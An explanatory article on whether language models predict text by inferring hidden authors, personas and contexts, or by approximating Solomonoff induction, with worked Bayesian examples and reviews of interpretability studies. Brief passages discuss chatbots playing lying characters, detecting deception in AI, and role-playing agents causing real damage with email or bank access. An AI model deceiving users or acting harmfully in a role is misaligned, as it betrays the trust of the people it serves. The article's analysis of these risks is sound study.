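# Language models as inferrers of the hidden authors and contexts behind text

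## How predicting the next word can involve guessing the author

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large collection of documents. Most of those documents were written by a person who had some purpose, some reader in mind, and more or less knowledge of the subject. These facts affect which words appear, but the collection mostly lacks labels for them. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity that affects the data a latent variable. On one view, predicting text well amounts to inferring the latent variables behind it: who is writing, what that person believes and wants, and where the text comes from.

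### Tokens, log loss and the stages of training

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary of a large model at 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens before it.

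Training scores each prediction by its log loss:

loss = −log₂ p(the token that actually came next)

With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is measured in bits. A token that had a probability of one half adds 1 bit of loss, a token at one eighth adds 3 bits, and a token that was nearly certain adds almost none. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss. Because confident mistakes produce large losses, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies.

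A network trained only to predict the next word is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes the post-training that usually follows. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the network's parameters to make the Assistant's turns more helpful and accurate. The post calls the Assistant a persona, a character whose replies the network predicts, distinct from the network itself. Fine-tuning means any further training of an already trained network, often on a small dataset. Some researchers treat the examples in that dataset as evidence about who is speaking.

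### A mixture of authors

Kong and colleagues consider how to continue a sentence in which people go to a bar, meet old friends and "order a". The likely next words are "beer" or "cocktail", but a model that used only the last few words would also have to allow for "three course menu". To avoid this, a model can either use the distant word "bar" directly or assume that each document has a latent context, here "friends in a bar", that shifts the probabilities of all its words. The second approach treats a document as the result of first drawing a context and then drawing words given that context.

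Authors can take the place of contexts. If *a* stands for a possible author, the probability of the next word is

p(next | text) = Σₐ p(next | a, text) × p(a | text)

For each possible author, take the probability that this author would write the word at this point, multiply it by the probability that this author is the one writing, and add up the results. The weights p(a | text) are the posterior, and Bayes' rule supplies them:

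p(a | text) = p(a) × p(text | a) ÷ Σ_b p(b) × p(text | b)

Here p(a) is the prior, which is how common the author is before any text appears, and p(text | a) is the probability that the author would have produced the text so far. The sum over *b* runs through all the candidate authors and makes the weights add up to one. A phrase that every author uses equally often leaves the posterior where it was. (A rival view has the sum run over computer programs, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, a weighting known as the universal prior.)

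For example, suppose that specialists write 20% of the posts on a health forum and beginners write 80%. A new post contains the phrase "upper respiratory tract infection", which a specialist would use at that point with probability 8% and a beginner with probability 2%. Multiplying each group's share of posts by its probability of using the phrase gives 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016 for specialists and 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for beginners, so the two are now equally likely. The next word is "self-limiting", which has probability 9% from a specialist and 1% from a beginner. The new products are 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the probability that a specialist wrote the post rises to 90%.

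The post continues "so antibiotics will", which a specialist and a beginner are equally likely to write. These words therefore leave the probability that the author is a specialist at 0.9. Suppose the next word must be "not" or "help", and a specialist writes "not" 95% of the time and a beginner 45% of the time. The predicted probability of "not" is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

| Evidence about the author | Specialist | Beginner | Probability of "not" |
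|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 55% |
| "upper respiratory tract infection" | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| The same, and "self-limiting" | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Neither phrase mentions drugs, and yet together they cut the loss on the word "not" from 0.86 bits to 0.15.

"Guessing" is imprecise here, because a predictor does better on average by weighing both possible authors than by choosing one. A predictor that assumed the author was the specialist would give "not" a probability of 95%, and would do slightly better whenever "not" came next. But on one such post in ten the next word is "help", and its loss would then be 4.3 bits instead of 3.3. On average, choosing one author adds about 0.03 bits of loss per prediction.

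p(text | a) can also be used to identify the author. *Inference through innovation processes tested in the authorship attribution task* (2023) describes a method that fits a predictive distribution to each candidate's known writings, cuts the disputed text into fragments, and picks the candidate whose distribution makes the fragments most probable. Language modelling instead sums over the possible authors, which leaves only the probability of the next word.

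### Author, narrator, character and context

On a health forum, the writer and the voice in the text are usually the same person, but in fiction they differ. The author is whoever produced the text, the narrator is the voice that tells it, and a character is someone whose words or thoughts the narrator reports. Mark Twain wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy with little schooling, narrates it and quotes characters who speak quite differently from him.

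A predictor may need to distinguish a character's beliefs from the author's within a few lines. Andreas gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Andreas described Pat as a physicist in the prompt, the model wrote that Pat expects both to fall at the same rate. When he wrote instead that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then explained why this was incorrect. The change in the prompt altered Pat's belief but not the narrator's physics. Marks and colleagues make a similar point with a story that a base model continued, in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. They argue that a good continuation requires modelling what Linda believes, what David wants, and the beliefs and aims of the story's "implicit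 author", the writer implied by the text.

Context here means the situation of writing, which includes the date, the publication, the intended readers and the purpose. A doctor writes differently to a patient than to a colleague, so the *a* in the formula has to stand for an author in a context. An author mixture is the distribution over text that results from weighting all such combinations by how common they are. This still doesn't describe all training text. Andreas concedes that people produced some of it with no particular communicative intention, and that some came from automated processes that had no intentions at all.

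### Three claims that are easy to confuse

It is tempting to go straight from the mixture formula to a statement about what goes on inside a language model. That step runs together three claims:

1. The best possible predictor of an author mixture behaves as if it inferred the author.
2. A trained network comes close to that behavior.
3. The network contains an explicit representation of the author.

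The claim about the best predictor is a mathematical result, which *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) sets out for sequences from a family of sources, where each sequence comes from a source newly drawn from a fixed prior. The expected log loss of any predictor equals the loss of the Bayesian mixture plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the mixture and the predictor. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the mixture is the unique optimum. (The 0.03 bits in the forum example is such a divergence.) The result determines the optimal probabilities but not how a system computes them. An impossibly large table with the right probabilities for every possible text would also be optimal, though no part of it would represent an author.

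Feder and Urbanke measured how close trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, get to optimal prediction. They used artificial sources for which they could compute the optimum. In the simplest, which resembles the forum, every sequence comes from one of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of a network trained on those two coins was 2.293 bits lower than that of a network trained on coins of every bias. For the corresponding ideal predictors, the difference is 2.290 bits.

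Harder sources needed bigger networks. In one such source, each symbol encoded a pair of independent processes, and the code changed from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks had excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol in two runs, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing (0.124). Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040, where the optimum was 0.038.

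The network also failed in much the same way as the Bayesian predictor. When Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols of a source so that it no longer belonged to the training family, the mismatch continued to hurt both predictors nearly equally, with a loss of 2.309 bits per symbol for the network and 2.299 for the Bayesian predictor. By analogy, a writer unlike anyone in the training mixture would remain hard to predict however long the text became.

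These results concern alphabets of at most 64 symbols and networks of at most 26 million parameters. Nobody knows the true mixture for web text, so nobody can measure the gap directly. Feder and Urbanke add that there is no Bayesian target to approach when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources. They also warn that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior; establishing that requires examining the network's internals.

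### Activations, probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each token position. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a list of running totals called the residual stream. In Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model, this list has 4,096 entries at each position and passes through 32 layers.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict a concept from another model's activations. For example, researchers might label texts as the work of specialists or beginners and fit a simple rule that tells the two apart from the activations alone. Success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, a limitation that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,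 2026) also stresses.

Steering means intervening on a model's activations to change what it writes, usually by adding a fixed vector (*AxBench*, 2025). If adding a "specialist" direction makes the output more expert, the direction has some causal influence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore counts steering among the most direct tests of whether a feature causes behavior or merely accompanies it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a Bayesian account in which text in the prompt reweighs latent concepts through their likelihoods, while steering changes their prior probabilities.

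Probes find only what researchers have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope each feature will correspond to just one. The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times larger than the list of activations, according to Zhang and colleagues. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of sparse autoencoder with 27 known concepts and found an imperfect match, with an average correlation below 0.8 for all four kinds.

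### Evidence for an explicit posterior

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect something like a posterior inside a network. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's final representation of a text is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of p(concept | text). This would explain why simple probes and added vectors work as well as they do. The conditions are demanding, though, because they require the model's predictions to have converged to the true distribution and the text to almost determine the concepts behind it.

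Most of the experimental evidence comes from hidden Markov models, artificial processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols. The posterior over those states, meaning the probability of each state given the symbols so far, can be computed exactly. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained on such data carry the posterior in a linear projection of their activations. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding to six openly available language models, prompted with 20,000-letter strings from 40 such processes. Linear probes recovered the posterior with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

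Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted the strings about as well as a rule that looks back only three to five letters. Such a rule needs no posterior over hidden states, so the model's accuracy alone could not show that it used one. Balcells and colleagues therefore replaced the posterior in the model's activations with one from a different history, and its predictions shifted to fit that history. Inserting a random posterior did not produce this shift.

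The posterior includes the next-letter probabilities, and the interventions may have worked through those alone, so it is unresolved whether the rest of the posterior affects later predictions. The hidden states of a letter generator are also far simpler than a person, and no one can compute an exact posterior for the author of a web page to compare with the activations.

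## The view that language models infer the authors of text

In the mixture formula, *a* can stand for anything about an author that affects the text. Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, gives it a psychological content. He argues that language models infer what a writer believes, wants and means to convey, and that these inferences affect what the models write next. He splits this into two claims:

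- C1: while predicting the next word, current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it.
- C2: these representations cause the model's predictions, much as a person's state of mind causes what the person says.

Both claims are about the inside of a trained network, so they go well beyond the mathematical result about the best possible predictor. Researchers can test C1 with a probe and C2 with steering.

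Language models only sometimes infer a coherent author. When Andreas gave GPT-3 the opening "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", it generated a continuation in which she had always made it for the narrator as a child. The text is grammatical, but nobody with a coherent set of beliefs would write it. Andreas thinks many of the poor outputs from 2022 models were failures of this kind.

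### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas borrows the belief–desire–intention model, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs *B* about the state of the world and desires *D* about what it should be like. From these the agent forms an intention *I*, which for a writer is usually an intention to convey something to a reader. The text *U* (for "utterance") carries out that intention. A corpus then arises in three steps, where ~ means "drawn from":

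(B, D) ~ p(B, D)

I ~ p(I | B, D)

U ~ p(U | I)

Only *U* ends up in the training data. The model learns a smoothed version of the overall distribution of texts, which sums over every state of mind that could have led to the same words:

p(U) = Σ p(U | I) × p(I | B, D) × p(B, D)

His example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". A model can predict a plausible next word from grammar and common knowledge. But if it happens to sample "sentient", the rest of the sentence has to come from someone who believes that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone has written such a sentence, so the model must predict what else a person with this belief would probably think.

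Andreas also offers a rough criterion for telling an agent's beliefs from its desires. A belief is a part of the agent's state that carries a lot of information about its past observations, while a desire is a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about the agent's actions.

### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

To show that prediction alone can produce such representations, Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which each article has one author. A-type authors believe one set of simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals", and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe every proposition in both sets, even those that contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles.

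Andreas sampled 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and used them to train an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running state. Nothing in the data identified the authors. Of the articles the trained network wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. For C2, he set the network's starting state to its average over A-type articles. The network then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions otherwise.

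An accuracy of 98% may be as high as any method could reach. Andreas specifies only that the two sets differ. If they are also equally large and have nothing in common, and each proposition is one token, an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from a single set. When that happens, the article so far looks just like the work of an A-type or B-type author. Since O-type authors write a third of the articles, even the best possible guesser would misidentify the author type of 1 article in 48, for an accuracy of 97.9%.

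So the network developed an internal variable that tracks the author and controls the output. It is less clear whether "author" is the right name for this variable. In this world, anyone can tell the author's type by checking whether propositions from one set or both have appeared so far, and the probe would work just as well on a network that merely kept this record. Andreas also built the corpus entirely from authors with fixed beliefs, so the network had little else to learn.

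### Why the loss rewards inferring the author

The encyclopedia example makes it easy to calculate how much inferring the author reduces a predictor's loss. If, as before, the sets are equally large and don't overlap, a predictor that ignores authorship always gives each set a probability of one half. Its loss from predicting which set each proposition comes from is therefore 1 bit per proposition, or 10 bits per article.

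A predictor that infers the author also starts at one half. But after one proposition from set A, the odds are 2 to 1 that the author is A-type rather than O-type, and the predictor gives another A proposition a probability of 83%. After five A propositions, this probability rises to 98.5%. The predictor's total loss on an A-type article is 1.6 bits instead of 10. Its loss on most O-type articles is somewhat higher, at 11.6 bits, because it allows for authors who believe only one set. Its average loss over the three types is 4.9 bits.

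There is a general reason why the cost on A-type articles is so small. Whichever author *a* wrote a text, the mixture gives the text a probability of at least p(a) × p(text | a). It follows that

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of a predictor that knows the author + log₂(1 ÷ p(a))

The last term is about 1.6 bits with three equally common authors, and about 20 bits for a kind of author that accounts for one document in a million. A mixture can lose at most this many bits by not knowing the author in advance, however long the document is. A predictor that never infers the author can keep losing bits on every word that the author's habits affect.

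Real text contains many of these habits, and they occur together because a writer's education, politics, native language and reason for writing affect the vocabulary, opinions, mistakes and direction of the argument all at once. A model could learn separately how each habit predicts every other, which would take 190 pairwise associations for 20 habits. A model that represents the kind of author needs only 20, one from the author to each habit, and any clue about the author improves its predictions of all the other habits.

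This shows that author inference would be efficient, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Andreas points to decades of work on grammar induction, in which programs that learn grammatical structure from unlabeled text often learn the wrong structure. Even a few dozen labeled examples helped a great deal in that work. He suggests that a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help language models in the same way.

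### Three case studies

Andreas then turns to three earlier studies for evidence from less artificial settings. He takes them to concern intentions, beliefs and desires. His summaries don't always match the original papers.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit nonetheless came to track whether a review was positive or negative. A simple threshold on this unit classified movie reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews to match, although one review written at the negative value opened with praise ("Great little item").

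Andreas treats the unit as a representation of the author's intention to praise or criticize. It could instead represent only the tone of the text so far, and Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of the review's local sentiment. In product reviews, intention and tone nearly always agree, so this experiment can't show which one the unit represents.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) is the study of beliefs. It used two transformers, BART and T5, and two kinds of text about changing situations: instructions for pouring and mixing beakers of colored liquid, and text adventure games. It tested whether linear probes could recover facts about each object from the models' activations, such as whether a chest was open. Andreas later gave the accuracy as up to 97%, which is the result for T5 on the adventure games when each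 object or pair of objects is scored separately. Guessing each object's most frequent final state, without a language model, gets 81.8%. The probe recovered the complete situation in 53.8% of cases for the games and 14.3% for the beakers.

To test whether a model's representations causally influence its output, Li and colleagues took a text in which one beaker is emptied and edited the model's representation so that a second beaker was empty too. The edit raised the share of instructions consistent with both beakers being empty from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART. Andreas's claim that the models then "never" produced instructions to pour from a beaker edited to be empty is too strong, because the edit often failed.

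It is also doubtful whether this study is about authors. Software generated the adventure games by making random moves, and the text for the editing experiment was also synthetic. The probes found the situation that the text describes. This resembles a belief mainly because, in the games, the probes could also distinguish what the player had not yet discovered from what was false.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) studied desires in *TruthfulQA*. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception, and tested the largest GPT-3 model on them with different opening texts. The default opening contained ordinary trivia questions with correct answers. A "helpful" version attributed the same answers to a Professor Smith, who was told to research each answer carefully and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. A "harmful" version contained a conspiracy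 theorist's answers to other questions.

| Opening text | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Andreas gives the default figure as roughly 38%, so the helpful opening raised the share of true answers by more than he reports. But Lin and colleagues count "I have no comment" as a true answer, and nearly all the gain came from answers that were true but uninformative. The harmful opening is better evidence. It left the share of informative answers unchanged and cut the share that were both informative and true by two fifths. We would expect this if GPT-3 inferred a kind of person from three answers and continued as that person. Since the researchers changed only the prompt and did not examine the network, the result can't show that GPT-3 represented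 the person explicitly.

### "Simulators"

A few months before Andreas's paper appeared, the pseudonymous writer janus published a long blog post called "Simulators". Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains that janus was reacting to earlier writers on AI safety, who had discussed agents that pursue a goal without further instructions, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that GPT models are none of these, though they can imitate all of them.

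According to janus, a network trained to predict text becomes a simulator when software repeatedly draws a token from its predictions and adds it to the text. janus calls the characters and other things the resulting text describes simulacra, and compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the lack of knowledge to the student and not to the laws. In the same way, janus attributes knowledge, goals and mistakes to the simulacra, and treats the network as the rule by which the text develops.

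Andreas would accept most of this, but a simulacrum need not be an author. It can be one of several characters in a scene, or something without a mind, such as the weather. It also need not resemble anyone who contributed to the training data, because language can describe people and situations that have never existed. Janus therefore finds it misleading to think of GPT as a collection of copied people from which the prompt selects one. In other respects janus commits to less. The post describes what the training objective rewards and reports no probes or interventions, whereas experiments inside a network could refute C1 and C2.

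janus also draws a conclusion about motives. During ordinary training on text, the network's own output never becomes its input, and nobody scores the consequences of what it would write. Training therefore gives it no reason to prefer one outcome in the world to another. janus rejects even the description of GPT as an actor that likes playing roles, since this adds a performer with wishes of its own.

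A later formal treatment, *Heads or Tails* (2025), adds the term "referent" for whatever is being simulated. If a model continues a letter in Darwin's style, Darwin is the referent and the voice in the letter is the simulacrum. The distinction is useful because a model can produce a definite character while inferring the real author badly.

### Role-play and the game of 20 questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) looked for a way to talk about chatbots without treating them as people. Their account draws heavily on "Simulators", according to *Large Language Models*, an overview on Imperial College London's website. They start from a chatbot built from a base model. Before the user's first message, its developers insert a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The model continues this text as such a character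 plausibly would, which Shanahan and colleagues call role-play.

Shanahan and colleagues think that a language model is more like a performer in improvised theater than an actor who has studied one scripted part, because it begins with many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. They say that the characters still consistent with the text are in "superposition", meaning a probability distribution over characters, which is close to the posterior over authors.

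They illustrate the idea with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. A person who had chosen an object at the start would not do this. The chatbot's behavior would change if the software let it write down an object in hidden notes. Andreas makes the same point about authors, arguing that the model starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs and that each word it draws adds information about who is speaking.

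The two accounts differ on what is inside the network. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters, so their account could hold even if C1 is false. They also restrict it to base models and warn that reinforcement learning may blur the distinction between simulator and simulacra. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the idea to post-trained assistants.

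### Whose beliefs they are

Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 which conditions aspartame causes. After the helpful opening, it replied that the sweetener is not known to cause any health problems. After the harmful one, it listed cancer, diabetes, autism and several other conditions. These answers would be contradictory if they came from one speaker, but on the author-inference view they came from two. The model gives "cancer" a high probability if a conspiracy theorist is answering and a low probability if a careful professor is, and these two predictions are compatible.

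Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition, because its training data come from people who disagree. Only the individual agents that the model represents in a particular context have beliefs. The articles from his encyclopedia network contradict one another, but many of them individually express a consistent set of beliefs.

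This changes what it means for a chatbot to get something wrong. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked who the world champions are, it answers "France", who won in 2018. In their view the model doesn't believe this. It plays a well-informed person from before the 2022 final, who would believe it. They contrast this with a chatbot that makes things up and with one that plays a liar, and suggest how to tell the cases apart:

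- A chatbot that makes things up will give answers with very different meanings when the user regenerates the reply.
- A chatbot that plays a sincere but misinformed character will keep giving much the same answer.
- A chatbot that plays a liar may be consistent too, but its story will depend on what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer will lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

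The network still has to store the information it uses to build these characters. In Andreas's story about Pat and the bowling ball, the narrator's physics stayed correct even when Pat's did not, and it would be natural to call the narrator's physics the model's knowledge. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that interpretability research could not systematically determine whether a model "knows" an answer that it gives only under a different prompt.

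It can be just as hard to say what a simulated author believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people usually infer an agent's beliefs from its actions by assuming they know roughly what it wants. With language models, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and in a plain conversation the only actions are words. A false sentence could come from a character who is sincerely mistaken or from one who is lying.

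### What the view does not claim

Defenders of this view do not say that language models are like people in general. Andreas credits a model that simulates an agent well with beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's planning and mapping software has them. He calls the representations in his case studies narrow slices useful for specific tasks, and all his evidence comes from English text. He also doubts that a network with a fixed number of layers can work out how to reach a goal the way a planning algorithm does, unless it writes down intermediate steps.

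A model can improve its predictions by inferring only a rough type of author, without identifying the person, as in the health forum example.

Shanahan and colleagues deny that any conscious being with its own agenda is behind the characters a chatbot plays. They still see a risk, because a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account can do real damage while playing a role.

### What would count against it

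Several observations would count against the view, or against one of its versions:

- Models might mix incompatible beliefs within a document as freely as the training data mix them across documents. In the encyclopedia, under the same assumptions as before, a predictor that ignored authorship would write a purely A-type article about once in 1,024 attempts. Andreas's network did so 31% of the time.
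- Traits that go together in real writers might not go together in a model's predictions. A specialist's vocabulary in the prompt should also change the predicted opinions and mistakes. If it only made more technical words likely, word association would be a sufficient explanation.
- Probes for an author's traits might stop working when the topic changes, which would suggest that they had detected the topic all along. This would undermine the evidence for C1.
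- Changing the representation of an author might leave the text as it was, or alter only a few words closely tied to the trait that the probe detects. This would count against C2, even if the probes themselves were accurate.
- In 20 questions, a base model without hidden notes might name the same object every time the user regenerates the answer, even when many common objects fit. It would then seem to have committed itself early, contrary to the role-play account. C1 and C2 would be unaffected.
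- Models might handle text from random or mechanical processes in just the same way, by inferring whatever hidden process produced it. C1 could still be true, but authors would then be only one kind of hidden cause among many, and a mixture of authors would be too narrow a description of the model's prior.

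## The view that language models approximate induction over programs

The rival view replaces authors with computer programs in the mixture formula. A good predictor then considers all the programs that could have produced the text so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and predicts what they would output next. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed this method in 1964 as an ideal for prediction of any kind. Several researchers now argue that language models approximate it.

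### Solomonoff's prior

Take a universal computer, which is one that can run any program. It reads its program one bit at a time and writes output that it can't later revise. Suppose that coin flips supply the bits. The flips begin with a given program *p* with probability 2^(−length(p)), so a particular 20-bit program turns up about once in a million attempts. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output of this process begins with *x*:

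M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) defines each program as ending at the bit where the computer has read enough to produce *x*, so that the same coin flips aren't counted twice. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. A string of a thousand repetitions of "01" has a short program, which needs only a loop and a number, but most strings of that length have no program much shorter than the string itself.

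The probability that *y* comes next is a ratio:

M(y | x) = M(xy) ÷ M(x)

This is Bayes' rule applied to programs. Those whose output conflicts with *x* drop out, and the others keep their relative weights. Suppose that only two programs fit the text so far, one of 20 bits that outputs 0 next and one of 25 bits that outputs 1. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 1, so the prediction is 0 with a probability of 97%. (Some programs produce *x* and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. Researchers often rescale them.)

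A program can use further coin flips to make random choices, so the prior also covers sources that are partly random, such as a biased coin or a person who might phrase the same thought in several ways.

### Why no computer can calculate it

Computing M(x) exactly would require knowing, for every program, whether its output will ever begin with *x*. Running a program can confirm that it does, but a program that has produced nothing after a billion steps may still output *x* later, and no general method can settle this for all programs. Running more programs for longer gives a rising lower bound on M(x), but never reveals how far the bound is from the true value. Predictions are harder still because they are ratios of two such values, and dividing one lower bound by another gives no bound on the ratio.

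Every predictor that a computer can run also fails on some sequence that Solomonoff's predictor can learn. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and always adding the bit to which it gives the lower probability. The predictor then never gives the next bit a probability above one half, while Solomonoff's eventually learns the sequence because a program can generate it. A trained language model is a predictor that a computer can run, so it can at most approximate Solomonoff's.

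### The case for the analogy

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) presents the idea as a set of hypotheses, without proofs. Solomonoff regarded nearly all methods of induction as approximations to his own, so it means little to say that transformers approximate it too. The paper's stronger hypothesis is that transformers approximate it more closely than any other existing method.

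In support, Young and Witbrock point out that transformers can in principle carry out any computation. They also cite evidence that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that, when trained alone, perform about as well as the whole. Training might then resemble induction, starting from something like a mixture of many programs and giving more weight to those that fit the data. As evidence against this view, they cite experiments in which transformers generalized well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on tasks that need more. As a fallback, they suggest that transformers mix simpler machines, such as automata with a fixed number of states.

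Other results make this fallback doubtful. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained small networks on strings that obey two rules, then gave them openings that broke one rule and checked whether the continuations still obeyed the other. Transformers did best on languages that need more memory than a finite automaton has. One of the simpler languages requires an even number of *a*'s, which an automaton with two states can check. Transformers followed that rule 44.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for LSTMs and 50% by chance. The transformers' results varied widely between training runs, however. For such cases, Mészáros and colleagues propose a Solomonoff-style ideal in which a predictor extends the simplest rules that fit its training data. But a transformer may differ from an automaton or a programming language in which rules are simple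 for it.

#### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train networks to do Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Five types of network learned to predict these outputs, with 64 million sequences per training run.

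The accompanying theory shows that the training data have the right distribution. As the data grew, a network would converge to a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on program length and running time, if it could represent that version and training found the representation. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and the conclusion tautological, so the experiments have to show what real networks learn.

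Larger networks generally predicted better, and all of them beat a loose upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, which the researchers calculated from the programs that generated the test sequences. Longer programs produced output that was harder to predict. The largest transformer matched the exact Bayesian mixture on a simpler family of sources, for which that mixture is computable. But transformers did badly on sequences from the same family that were 1,024 symbols long, four times the training length, and LSTMs did best. Young and Witbrock suspect that this was partly due to the way these transformers encoded position.

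It made sense for these networks to favor short programs, because short programs had produced more of their training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that people wrote web text, so it suits human tasks, to which random programs may not give a high probability. One of their random programs could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but they would hardly ever sample it. They suggest only that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt might be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) builds on this line of work to argue for pre-training models on randomly generated data.

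#### Training as a search for short programs

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that ordinary training on human text already approximates Solomonoff's prior. Their argument starts from the fact that a model that gives a text probability *P* can compress it to about log₂(1 ÷ *P*) bits, so a lower loss means a shorter compressed file. They then build a program from the compressed text, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed for generating a continuation. They build the model itself into the universal computer.

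Each such program outputs *x* and then continues it. The combined weight of these programs over all seeds, M̄(x), is therefore part of Solomonoff's sum, M(x), and can't exceed it. As training lowers the loss, the compressed text gets shorter and M̄(x) rises toward M(x). Wan and Mei conclude that training is an implicit search for short programs. They also show that the ratio M̄(xy) ÷ M̄(x) approximately equals the model's probability for the next token *y*, up to a factor that is the same for every token and cancels out.

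Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that a rising lower bound need not come close to the quantity it bounds. Other kinds of programs may contribute most of M(x). A later version of Wan and Mei's work assumes that M̄(x) and M(x) are close.

The construction uses nothing about the language model except that it assigns probabilities and can run on a computer. If we replaced the model with an exact author mixture, the same steps would show that the mixture approximates Solomonoff induction, so we can't use the result to determine which of the two a language model resembles. Building the model into the computer also means that its size doesn't count toward the length of the program. Seven billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits, and a program that had to include them would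 have almost no weight in the sum for any short text.

Wan and Mei also tested a practical prediction. They gave each of four models ten worked examples of a text classification task, choosing examples whose correct labels the model had assigned either low or high probability. The low-probability examples led to higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This fits their theory, but a predictor that infers authors would also tend to learn most from examples it had considered improbable.

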